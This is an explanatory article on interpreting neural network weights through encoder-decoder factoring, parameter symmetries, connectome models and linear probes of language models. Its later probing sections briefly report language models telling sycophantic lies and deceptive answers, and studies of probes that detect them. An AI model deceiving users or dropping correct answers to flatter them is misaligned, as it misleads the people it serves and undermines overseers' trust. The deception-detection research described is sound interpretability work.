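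$$ED = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 1.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W - ED = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squares of the original weights add up to 8 and the squares of the leftover weights add up to 3, so the assumed encoders fail to account for 37.5% of the squared weight. Multiplying the leftover matrix by the tuning curves gives the missing input to the three units, which is −½|*x*|, |*x*| and ½|*x*|. Unit 2 receives input even though its assumed encoder is zero. All the missing input is a multiple of |*x*|, the quantity the analyst left out.

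A small leftover is weaker evidence than a large one, because different encoders can rebuild the same matrix equally well. But a large leftover isn't always a reason to reject a reading. Suppose we add a third sending unit to the example, with the same tuning curve as the first, max(0, *x*). We then raise the first unit's weight to receiving unit 2 by 5 and give the new unit a weight of −5 to the same receiving unit. The two changes cancel for every input. The correct encoders still yield *x* and |*x*|, but about a quarter of the squared weight is now left over.

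To guard against this, an analyst can measure the leftover in the input that the receiving units get, as well as in the weights:

$$\frac{\langle \lVert (W - ED)\,a(x) \rVert^2 \rangle}{\langle \lVert W a(x) \rVert^2 \rangle}$$

With the duplicated unit, this fraction is correctly zero. With the wrong encoders it is again 37.5%, because the two original sending units are equally active on average and never active together. In a real layer the two measures can differ widely. If the leftover fraction is large when measured on the weights but small when measured on the inputs, the leftover weights cancel out on the inputs that the analyst averaged over, but they may not cancel out on others.

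### The 2003 experiment

Eliasmith and Anderson tried the method on what they call a communication channel, a connection meant to pass on a number *x* unchanged. They connected one population of 200 spiking model neurons to another of the same size, starting with random weights. A learning rule then adjusted the weights while white noise covering the range of *x* served as the signal.

The rule makes the activity of each receiving neuron vary as much as possible, on the reasoning that a neuron whose activity varies more can carry more information about the signal. If $a_i$ is the activity of sending neuron *i*, $b_j$ that of receiving neuron *j*, and $\bar b_j$ the running average of $b_j$, then the weight changes by

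$$\Delta w_{ji} = \kappa\, a_i\,(b_j - \bar b_j)$$

whenever neuron *j* is active, and stays the same otherwise. The constant κ sets the speed of learning. A connection grows stronger if the sending neuron is active while the receiving neuron fires above its average, which makes this a Hebbian rule, one that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Nothing in the formula mentions encoders, decoders or the value of *x*.

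With the random starting weights, the receiving population represented *x* badly. After learning, its error was comparable to that of the sending population. Eliasmith and Anderson then used the pseudo-inverse of the receiving neurons' encoding weights, a single column of 200 numbers, to extract 200 decoders from the learned matrix. If the encoders are all +1 or −1, each decoder is the mean of one sending neuron's 200 outgoing weights, after flipping the sign of those that go to neurons with encoder −1. They multiplied the encoders and decoders to get a reconstructed matrix. For comparison, they also calculated an analytic matrix from the design formula, without learning.

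The three matrices were visibly different, but the networks that used them performed about equally well. Eliasmith and Anderson plot the errors on a scale of ±0.03 for the learned, reconstructed and analytic weights, and ±0.5 for the random weights. The analytic weights did slightly better than the learned and reconstructed ones. All three matrices divided the receiving population about equally into neurons that fire more as *x* rises and neurons that fire more as it falls. Connections between neurons with opposite tuning tended to be negative, and the positive connections were stronger between neurons with more similar tuning.

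The reconstructed matrix works as well as the learned one with far fewer free parameters, since all its rows are multiples of the same 200 decoders. This is evidence that the factoring kept what mattered for this task. The discarded part of the learned matrix may largely be left over from the random starting weights. The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the sending neuron's activity, so it cannot remove any pattern in the starting weights whose effects on the receiving neurons cancel out for every value of *x*. *Obtaining Arbitrary Prescribed Mean Field Dynamics for Recurrently Coupled Networks*, a 2016 paper, deliberately uses the non-uniqueness of the solution to generate two more networks from one that adds up its input over time, all with the same spread of neuron properties.

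The experiment was an easy test of reading weights, though. The connection carried one number, so the encoding assumption required little more than knowing which neurons prefer high values and which prefer low ones. The experimenters also knew beforehand that the function was the identity. The book presents the matrices and the errors, but not the decoding function that the extracted decoders produce, which is the curve an analyst with an unknown network would want. The errors can't fully replace that curve, because they measure how well a weighted sum of the receiving activities recovers *x*, and such a sum might do so fairly well even if the connection somewhat distorted *x*.

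The experiment also did not involve a more complicated learned function. Eliasmith and Anderson explain that maximising the variance constrains only one degree of freedom. A connection that computes a polynomial with *N* adjustable coefficients needs a rule that can change all *N* independently and consistently across the population, using only signals available at each connection, and they had no such rule. They call their analysis a beginning and suggest that other methods might extract more of the structure in a learned matrix.

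### Later work on learned weights

Later studies that put a learned matrix through all six steps are hard to find, and none seems to have applied them to a function that the analysts did not already know. Researchers have mostly worked in the design direction. Adamiat and colleagues, for example, use it to build a spiking controller for a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley. Studies that start from learned weights tend to obtain their encoders some other way, rather than assuming them afterwards.

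One option is to build the encoders into the learning rule. MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011), in *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, modelled the 40 or so neurons that hold a goldfish's eyes still. They first derived a rule for adjusting the decoders, then multiplied it by each receiving neuron's gain and encoder to get a rule for the weights. Every weight change is therefore a product of the chosen encoders and some change in the decoders. If the weights start in the form *ED* and noise doesn't disturb them, they stay in that form, and an analyst who knew the encoders would find no leftover.

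MacNeil and Eliasmith judged the weights by plotting the represented eye position against the actual one after a single pass through the network, which is close to plotting a decoding function, and by measuring how fast the eye drifted. When the learning rule was applied to the calculated optimal weights without added noise, the average error of a single pass rose from 0.129 to 0.183 degrees, but the drift slowed, with its time constant rising from 41 to 122 seconds. The single-pass curve relied on average firing rates, whereas the simulated neurons emitted individual spikes. In a network that feeds its output back into itself, the function can look slightly worse while behaviour over time improves.

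Sometimes the encoders are present elsewhere in the network. Brendel, Bourdoukan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to represent signals spike by spike*, studied populations whose neurons receive outside signals through feedforward weights *F* and influence one another through recurrent weights Ω. They proved that their learning rule drives the recurrent weights towards

$$\Omega = -FD$$

where *D* is a matrix of decoders. The recurrent connections then subtract the population's current estimate of the signals from the signals themselves, so each neuron responds to the remaining error. An analyst could take the encoders directly from *F*, and theory even predicts the decoders: those of a given neuron are twice the average error just before it fires. This is much firmer ground than an assumption, but it depends on a rule that Brendel and colleagues derived to produce exactly this structure.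 It gives no reason to expect the same from weights that another training procedure has produced.

Another approach uses recorded activity instead of encoders. *Where's the Noise?* (2015) applies singular-value decomposition to a learned recurrent matrix. This technique splits any matrix into pairs of input and output patterns, each pair with its own strength. The input patterns must be at right angles to one another, and so must the output patterns. The study then matches every pattern to the most similar of 2,500 recorded activity states to show which transitions the learned connections favour. The right-angle requirement replaces the encoding assumption and is no more neutral. In the worked example, it would produce max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), the activities of the individual sending units, rather than *x* or |*x*|.

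*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) examines a small machine learning network trained to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 input features. The network's encoder and decoder are already separate matrices, so there is nothing to factor. To test how they are related, the study replaced the trained decoder with a scaled pseudo-inverse of the encoder, which raised the network's loss, the error measure used in training, by only 15%. Like the 2003 reconstruction, this replacement tests a simple description of some weights by running the network with it.

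*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) comes closer to the original factoring. It treats a layer's weight matrix as the product of a decoding matrix, which turns patterns of activity into features, and a coding matrix, which turns combinations of those features into new patterns. The patterns that stand for each feature are its codes, which have the same role as the encoders in *W* = *ED*. An analyst can use the weights to describe which features each new feature is computed from only after finding the codes.

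## Choosing the encoders, and what stays ambiguous

When the assumed encoders leave no leftover weight, the reading fits, but other encoders will fit equally well. Eliasmith and Anderson write that a weight matrix has "no isolated 'right' decomposition" and that one can choose among decompositions only by understanding the larger system. The possible readings of a layer still have much in common, and an analyst can rule some out from the tuning curves alone.

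### One matrix, many readings

Suppose *E* and *D* multiply to give *W*, and let *M* be any square matrix that has an inverse. Then

$$W = ED = (EM)(M^{-1}D)$$

because *M* and its inverse cancel. The encoders *EM* and the decoders *M*⁻¹*D* therefore rebuild the weights exactly as well as *E* and *D* do.

In the worked example with two ReLU units, the analyst found the decoders (1, −1) for *x* and (1, 1) for |*x*|. If we choose *M* = *D*, the decoders become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoders become *W* itself:

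$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the factors on the left, the layer passes on *x* and |*x*|, and unit 3 responds equally to both. With the factors on the right, it passes on the positive part of *x*, max(0, *x*), and the negative part, max(0, −*x*). Unit 1 then responds to their difference, unit 2 to their sum, and unit 3 to the positive part alone. Neither reading leaves any weight over, so the leftover test can't distinguish them.

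The two factors contain ten numbers, and *W* has six. The four extra numbers are the entries of *M*, which has *d*² entries when a layer passes on *d* quantities. If the layer passes on a single quantity, *M* is one number, and the readings differ only in scale and sign, for example −2*x* instead of *x*.

Whatever *M* is, the three receiving units get the same inputs, so all these readings give the same input-output map for the layer. They also share the same set of available functions, since each decoding function in one reading is a weighted sum of those in another. For example, max(0, *x*) is ½*x* + ½|*x*|. An analyst can therefore say, without assuming any encoders, that everything this layer passes on has the form *px* + *q*|*x*|. Saying that the layer represents *x* and |*x*| specifically requires evidence from elsewhere.

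### Weights that make no difference

As the duplicated sending unit showed earlier, the weights themselves can also change without changing what the layer does. The same happens if the third sending unit's activity is instead the sum of the first two, which is |*x*|. For every input,

$$\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) - |x| = 0$$

so adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to a row of the weight matrix has no effect on the receiving unit. Unit 2 gets the same input from the weights (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (6, 6, −5). Someone who drew a wiring diagram from the largest weights would connect unit 2 to different senders in each case. The number of quantities can mislead too. If unit 2 has the weights (0, 0, 1) and the other two receiving units ignore the new sender, an exact factoring of the matrix needs three quantities, although the layer still passes on only two independent functions.

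A restricted range of inputs has a similar effect. If *x* is never negative, the unit with activity max(0, −*x*) is always silent, and its outgoing weights can have any values. On this range *x* and |*x*| are also the same function, so the layer passes on only *x*. Gradient descent, like the learning rule in the 2003 experiment, changes a weight in proportion to the sending unit's activity. If the training data contained no negative inputs, the silent unit's outgoing weights may therefore still have their random starting values. An analyst who plots the decoding functions from −1 to 1 will still see a definite curve for negative inputs. It correctly predicts how the layer would respond to them, but the network did not learn that response from the training data.

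Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, measured how much of this freedom trained networks have. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on images of handwritten digits, then looked for changes to one layer's weights that would not affect the outputs for 10,000 training images. Changes like adding (1, 1, −1), which leave the next units' inputs unchanged, accounted for 0–7% of the independent directions in which the weights of the second and third hidden layers could move. When they counted every direction in which a small change has no first-order effect on the outputs, the share rose to 16–64%.

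Much of the additional freedom, especially in the second hidden layer, came from units that are active for only some of the images. A ReLU unit's incoming weights don't affect the network's output for an image as long as the unit stays off. Other weight changes alter the layer's activity, but the later layers remove the effect. In both cases the total input to the receiving units changes while the network's output doesn't, so the network's outputs on a set of images don't determine even a single layer's input-output map.

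The share of free directions depends heavily on the architecture. After 500 passes through the training data, the share in the second hidden layer was 6.7% in a network with 32 units per layer and 87.9% in one with 256. At 128 units per layer, going from two hidden layers to five reduced the share from 79.9% to zero. For networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found a similarly large set of nearly free directions, but none that were exactly free.

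In the two-unit example, one negative input is enough to make the silent unit's weights matter. The digit networks were less sensitive to new inputs. Doubling the image set with new images from the same source left 93.8–99.0% of the freedom in the hidden layers. Using pure noise instead of digits left about 99% in the second and third hidden layers. The freedom therefore wasn't mainly due to having too few images, although an input designed to switch on a particular silent unit could still reveal weights that these tests did not.

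### Which functions a population can support

An analyst can find redundant units from the tuning curves, before looking at the outgoing weights. The matrix Γ of average products of activities, which appears in the formula for the decoders, contains the necessary information. If $n$ is a list of multipliers for the sending units, then

$$n^{\top}\Gamma\, n = \left\langle \Big(\sum_i n_i\, a_i(x)\Big)^2 \right\rangle$$

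so the left-hand side is zero exactly when the weighted sum of activities vanishes on the inputs in the average. For the three units above, with *x* spread evenly between −1 and 1,

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

In chapter 7 of their book, Eliasmith and Anderson apply singular-value decomposition to Γ. Because Γ is symmetric, the input and output patterns are the same, and each pattern is a set of decoders with total length 1. Summing the tuning curves, weighted by a pattern's decoders, gives a function, and the pattern's singular value is the average square of that function.

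| Decoders | Function | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2)/√6 | $1.22\,\lvert x\rvert$ | 1/2 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | $0.71\,x$ | 1/6 |
| (1, 1, −1)/√3 | 0 | 0 |

This population can pass on only weighted sums of *x* and |*x*|, whatever its outgoing weights are. For inputs between 0 and 1, the singular values are ⅔, 0 and 0, and the population can pass on only multiples of *x*.

This rules out some readings in advance. The population's best approximation to *x*² is the ¾|*x*| found earlier, and its mean squared error is only about 6% of the target's mean square, so "roughly *x*²" is a fair description. For the wave cos(2π*x*), the best decoders are all zero, so we can reject a claim that *W* extracts that wave from these units without examining *W*.

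The calculation also suggests a way to simplify the weights before factoring them, which is to subtract from each row of *W* its components along the patterns whose singular value is zero. The rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (6, 6, −5) all become (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), the smallest weights that have the same effect. Any remaining differences between rows then reflect differences in what the receiving units get, at least on the inputs included in the average.

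In larger populations the singular values usually shrink gradually, so the analyst needs a cut-off. Eliasmith and Anderson base it on the noise. If each unit's activity has independent noise of variance σ², decoders whose squares sum to 1 produce a weighted sum with noise of the same variance. A function whose singular value is below σ² is then weaker than the noise, so including it makes the estimate worse. An artificial network with no added noise has only rounding errors, so it can use large weights to extract a function with a tiny singular value. For such a network, a low singular value makes a reading less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

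The number of units also limits readings that involve several quantities. For broad, nearly straight tuning curves, the singular values come in groups. With two inputs, the second-order terms *x*₁², *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₂² have about equal support, and there is a steep drop to the third-order terms. The number of terms of order *l* for *d* quantities is

$$\frac{(l + d - 1)!}{l!\,(d - 1)!}$$

With ten quantities, this gives 1 constant, 10 first-order terms, 55 second-order terms and 220 third-order terms, for a total of 286. A population of 200 units can't supply that many independent terms, so it can't support every third-order polynomial of ten quantities.

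Calculating Γ from the actual tuning curves is safer than relying on their general shape. Eliasmith and Anderson note that nearly straight tuning curves support a straight line better than a parabola only if the units cover the input range evenly. That ordering can fail if the units cluster near the ends of the range. Γ also doesn't distinguish between readings that use the same functions, so both readings of the two ReLU units pass this test.

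### Symmetries between whole networks

*M* can be any invertible matrix because no nonlinearity comes between decoding a quantity and encoding it again. When a nonlinearity separates two weight matrices, fewer changes leave the function intact. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these symmetries. The table shows some of them, including the reordering and scaling that limit what queries can reveal about a ReLU network.

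| Between the two weight matrices | Changes that never affect the output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any invertible matrix |
| The same nonlinearity in every unit | Reordering the units |
| ReLU | Reordering, and scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same positive factor |
| Tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric about zero | Reordering, and flipping the signs of all a unit's incoming and outgoing weights |
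| A nonlinearity that rescales the whole layer according to its length | Any rotation |

The scaling symmetry holds only for ReLU and similar nonlinearities. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it fails for the S-shaped nonlinearities tanh and sigmoid. Units that share a nonlinearity can always be reordered, and a layer of 128 units has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ orderings.

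These symmetries make some common shortcuts invalid, such as comparing two networks weight by weight. In a ReLU network, large incoming weights don't make a unit important, because its outgoing weights may be correspondingly small. To catch such errors, we can rescale and reorder some units, repeat the analysis, and discard any conclusion that changes. Decoding functions pass this check. For example, if we multiply a sending unit's activity by ten, its outgoing weights and decoders shrink by the same factor, so the decoding function stays the same.

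Networks with units to spare have further symmetries. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue them for networks with one hidden layer. Units can duplicate each other or cancel out, and ReLU units can also exchange straight lines. Since max(0, *z*) equals ½|*z*| + ½*z*, two units that have the same crease but face opposite ways differ only by a straight line, which other units can supply. For example,

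$$|x| = 2\max(0, x) - \max(0, x+1) + \max(0, -x-1) + 1$$

holds for every *x*, although none of the units on the right computes the negative part of *x*. The two ReLU units of the worked example also produce |*x*| when added together, and one of them does compute the negative part. What the two networks have in common is the total amount of |*z*| at each crease, plus one overall straight line. Theiss and colleagues prove that ReLU networks are equivalent under the symmetries in their catalogue exactly when these totals agree. This favours describing the function itself in terms of *x* and |*x*|, while the positive and negative parts describe how one particular network produces it.

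The same freedom affects arguments based on activity. Researchers often compare networks, or a network and a brain, by measuring how similar the activity patterns are for each pair of inputs. Theiss and colleagues built networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated similarity measurements. One way is to add a hidden unit with zero outgoing weights and scale up its incoming weights, so that it dominates the activity without affecting the output. They prove that wider networks allow a greater range of similarity scores, up to limits that don't depend on the function.

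Assuming that the network has the smallest total squared weight among its equivalents can remove much of this freedom. Under certain conditions, the similarities between activity patterns are then unique. Many training procedures penalise large weights and so push networks towards this minimum, but an analyst would have to check how close a given network is to it. The same rule helps less with the factoring *W* = *ED*, because choosing the smallest encoders and decoders still leaves *M* free to be any rotation or reflection.

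### Evidence for a choice of encoders

An analyst needs independent evidence for only some of the encoders. In the worked example, *M* has four entries, and the encoders of units 1 and 2 together contain four numbers. If the analyst has good reason to think that unit 1 responds only to one quantity and unit 2 only to the other, *M* is fixed and the weights give unit 3 the encoder (1, 1). In general, the encoders of *d* units are enough for *d* quantities, however many receiving units the layer has, provided that none of these encoders is a linear combination of the others. Evidence about any other unit can then be used to test the reading.

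Such evidence is easiest to get at a network's inputs and outputs, where its builders know what the numbers stand for. In the last weight matrix of an image classifier, for example, each receiving unit represents the score for one label. In a brain, sense organs and muscles provide a similar starting point. The further a layer is from either end, the more the reading of its weights depends on assumptions about the layers in between.

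Measured tuning can help us choose between assumptions about the encoders if those assumptions predict different responses. Eliasmith and Anderson give an example from their model of the vestibular system, which senses the head's movements. One step in the model multiplies angular velocity and acceleration, each a vector with three components. If a single population takes in both vectors, its neurons should have preferred directions in a six-dimensional space. If several populations each multiply one pair of components, the preferred directions should lie in two-dimensional spaces. Both arrangements compute the same product, but an experimenter could distinguish them by recording from the neurons.

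Such an experiment requires quantities that can vary separately, but |*x*| can't change while max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*) both stay fixed. Plotting responses against *x* only confirms the input-output map, which is the same under both readings of the worked example, so it can't settle which reading is right.

One reason to consider single units as candidates is that a ReLU acts on each unit separately, and an arbitrary mixture of units would not pass through it unchanged. In the worked example this favours the positive and negative parts, because each has its own sending unit. But a unit need not stand for something a person could describe. A layer may have more features than units, in which case features must share units and some of the weights may be only interference between features. If the nonlinearity leaves any rotation free, this argument doesn't support choosing single units.

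The wider system can also justify a choice, under the rule that a population represents the quantity that all its decoded outputs are functions of. Eliasmith and Anderson apply this rule to an imagined population that receives horizontal and vertical velocity. One target decodes the squared speed, another the vertical velocity, and a third the cube of the sum of the two components. All three are functions of the velocity vector, so the population represents that vector, even though no target decodes it directly. A more complicated quantity would require a more complicated encoding rule, which would be unlikely to give the neurons reasonable tuning curves.

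A layer's encoders determine the decoders for its incoming weights. They also help explain the layer's own tuning curves, which the analyst needs to read its outgoing weights. An assumption about the encoders that makes one weight matrix look simple may therefore make the next one look complicated. If none of this evidence is available, it is better to report the set of possible functions, *px* + *q*|*x*|, than to pick two and present them as what the layer represents.

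### Known wiring, unknown neurons

Neuroscientists face a related ambiguity with a connectome, a map of the synapses between the neurons in a piece of brain. It supplies at least part of the weight matrix, although the sign and strength of each synapse may remain uncertain. It leaves out each neuron's gain and bias, which for an artificial network can be read from its files. Depending on those gains and biases, the same wiring can produce many different patterns of activity.

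In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many recordings it takes to remove this ambiguity. They simulated pairs of recurrent networks, each with a teacher that stood in for the brain and a student that had the same connections but not the teacher's gains, biases and other single-neuron properties. They adjusted these properties in the student until it matched the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons, then examined its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers used the wiring of real fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks the adult's heading.

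A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance. The minimum number depended on the dimensionality of the activity (how many independent patterns are needed to describe it), not on the number of neurons, so a circuit of 1,000 neurons may need no more recordings than a circuit of 100 if the activity of both has the same low dimensionality. When the student didn't have the connectome, the predictions failed. For 1,000 neurons, there are then up to a million connections to infer in addition to 2,000 gains and biases. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also used their theory to estimate which neurons an experimenter should record first.

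This resembles how *d* encoders determine the reading of a layer of any size, though the two results concern different unknowns. The fly simulations also tested whether a student could predict activity, which is less demanding than recovering the neurons' properties. A student can predict activity correctly with some of its gains and biases wrong, if those errors have little effect on the activity.

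Knowledge of the circuit's task can take the place of recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model from the measured connections of 64 cell types in the fruit fly's motion pathways. They trained the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses so that the model could detect visual motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. Lappalainen and colleagues found that the approach is more likely to work when each neuron connects to relatively few others, as in brains.

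The model's function was assumed here, much as the encoders are assumed when factoring a weight matrix, and the recordings independently supported it. But a model fitted to recordings from an undisturbed circuit could predict all of them and still be wrong about what happens when an experimenter intervenes. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes neurons with very different internal properties that behave alike in isolation but respond differently to the same disturbance.

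## Telling what can be decoded from what the network uses

An analyst who has no good evidence for a choice of encoders can fit decoders to the layer's recorded activity without using the connection weights. A linear probe is one such decoder. It computes a weighted sum of activities meant to recover some quantity, such as the position of an object or the truth of a statement. The weights into the next layer also imply decoders, because each receiving unit gets a weighted sum of the same activities. But a probe's weights are fitted to the analyst's labels, and the network may contain no similar weights.

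Suppose a single unit receives *x* from the layer with activities max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), through the weights (1, −1). A probe for |*x*| gets the decoders (1, 1) and is exactly right for every input. If we add 0.3 to both activities, the probe's estimate of |*x*| rises by 0.6, but the unit's input stays the same. A later layer could still calculate |*x*|, but it would have to do so from *x*. Probes for *x* and max(0, *x*) also score perfectly, so we can't use probing to choose between the earlier readings of this layer either.

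### Fitting and scoring a probe

To fit a probe, an analyst runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activity *h* for each one, and finds the weights *w* that best predict the labels. If the label is a number, least squares will do, as it did for Eliasmith and Anderson's decoders. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to look for the positions of objects in a language model's activity. For a yes-or-no label, the usual choice is logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) fits its probes by minimising

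$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid s_i) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad p(y_i = 1 \mid s_i) = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

where $s_i$ is a sentence, $y_i$ its label, and σ a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels a low probability. The second discourages large weights, much as the noise variance on the diagonal of Γ does for decoders.

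The analyst then scores the probe on inputs that weren't used to fit it. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the property gets a higher value than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

### When the probe does the work

A small network can also serve as a probe, and it will find patterns that a weighted sum misses. But if the activity still identifies the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from that activity, whether or not the original network computed any part of the answer.

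In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word. They also trained probes on a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tags. They proposed measuring selectivity, the accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus the accuracy on the control task.

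| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points and greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), which complicated the comparison between the layers. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify each word.

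That explanation suggests a weakness in control tasks, since a high control score may come from the activity as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% on a similar control task for its own method. This made the method the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to current models. It fits probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the paper also fits probes to labels shuffled among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and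 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Quantities that stand in for one another

A selective probe may still decode the wrong quantity. Suppose an analyst wants to decode *x* from the two ReLU units but records only positive inputs, for which the second unit outputs 0. The smallest probe weights that fit these data are (1, 0). The resulting probe computes max(0, *x*), so it is exact for positive inputs but outputs 0 for every negative one.

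In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) note that a decoder should be able to distinguish one photograph of a cat from one of a dog using activity in the retina, even though that activity doesn't cleanly separate the two categories. Testing the decoder on new recordings of the same photographs wouldn't reveal this limitation, but testing it on photographs of other cats and dogs would. Even if a decoder passed that test, we wouldn't know whether it relied on ears or eyes.

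Probes of language models can rely on similar shortcuts. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted to a small language model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. *Rift* notes that the probe may have picked up the prompt template that all the lies shared.

The size of a probe's weights can also mislead. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder that uses one measurement to cancel noise in another. If unit 1 has activity *s* + *n* and unit 2 has only the noise *n*, the weights (1, −1) recover *s* exactly. Unit 2 gets as large a weight as unit 1, although on its own it carries no information about *s*.

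They warn more broadly that decoding reveals "the products, not the process" of the brain's computation. A stimulus decoder works backwards from activity to the stimulus, while the brain works forwards to behaviour, and a weighted sum can't reproduce the nonlinear steps in between. Similarly, a probe of an artificial network might show that a layer contains the sum of two numbers without showing how the network added them.

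### How well probes hold up on new data

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth probes transfer between kinds of statement. They fitted probes to the activity of Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. On sycophantic lies, where the model had dropped its original answer to agree with the user, the probes' AUROC was about 0.55. A single probe fitted to all five kinds and the sycophantic lies did well on all of them. The activity therefore contained a direction that worked for all of these, but fitting probes to narrower training sets had not found it.

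*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern. Probes fitted to one set of deceptive answers scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three other deception tests, while probes fitted to data from those tests scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

In the largest comparison, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers are reliable. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the answers. Linear probes trained by gradient descent averaged 0.52 on data like their training set. The average fell to 0.24 when the probes were trained on a mixture of other datasets, and to 0.26 when they were trained only on a different task. For short answers, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no training, predicted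 reliability better than nearly every existing probe method when the test data differed from the probes' training data.

Grammar is a more favourable case. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes on grammatical phenomena other than the ones they were fitted to, and most still worked. Probes were more accurate on their own phenomenon, by an average of 14.0% at the word where the error appears and 6.64% at the end of the sentence. The drop on new data thus depends heavily on the quantity being decoded, and a developer has to measure it for the intended use. Long texts and multi-turn conversations remain difficult for probes, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

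Comparing the weights of two probes doesn't reliably show whether they will transfer. With the redundant third unit from the earlier example, whose activity is |*x*|, the probes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) do the same job, yet their directions are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Ying and colleagues instead used

$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma\, v}}$$

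where Σ is the covariance of the activities in the test data. This ignores differences along directions in which the activity never varies, and for the two probes for |*x*| it equals 1. In their experiments it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

### Present but unused

A probe that transfers perfectly may still detect something the network never uses. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied language models that complete rhyming couplets. They fitted probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activity at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. In the largest model of each of three families, the probes could decode the rhyme.

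Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme at the best layer, although with only five pairs of prompts the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none switched at any layer, and both models continued to rely on the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui point out that information about the rhyme could collect at the line break simply because that position attends to the rhyming word.

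Information that a network seems not to use can still affect its output. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) describes audio-language models whose answers reflect only part of the tone-of-voice information that a probe can decode. Pushing the models' activity along the direction for tone changed the answers' probabilities, so the path from tone to answer exists, but the models give it too little weight.

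### What probes are good for

Probes need labelled inputs and a way to record activity, but no assumption about the encoding. They also take little compute. A probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights and a bias, compared with the model's eight billion weights, and collecting its data takes one forward pass per example. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that linear probes are easy to compare across layers and hard to confuse with a network that solves the task itself. More elaborate methods don't always do better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), plain logistic regression outperformed probes built on automatically discovered features when the test data differed from the training data.

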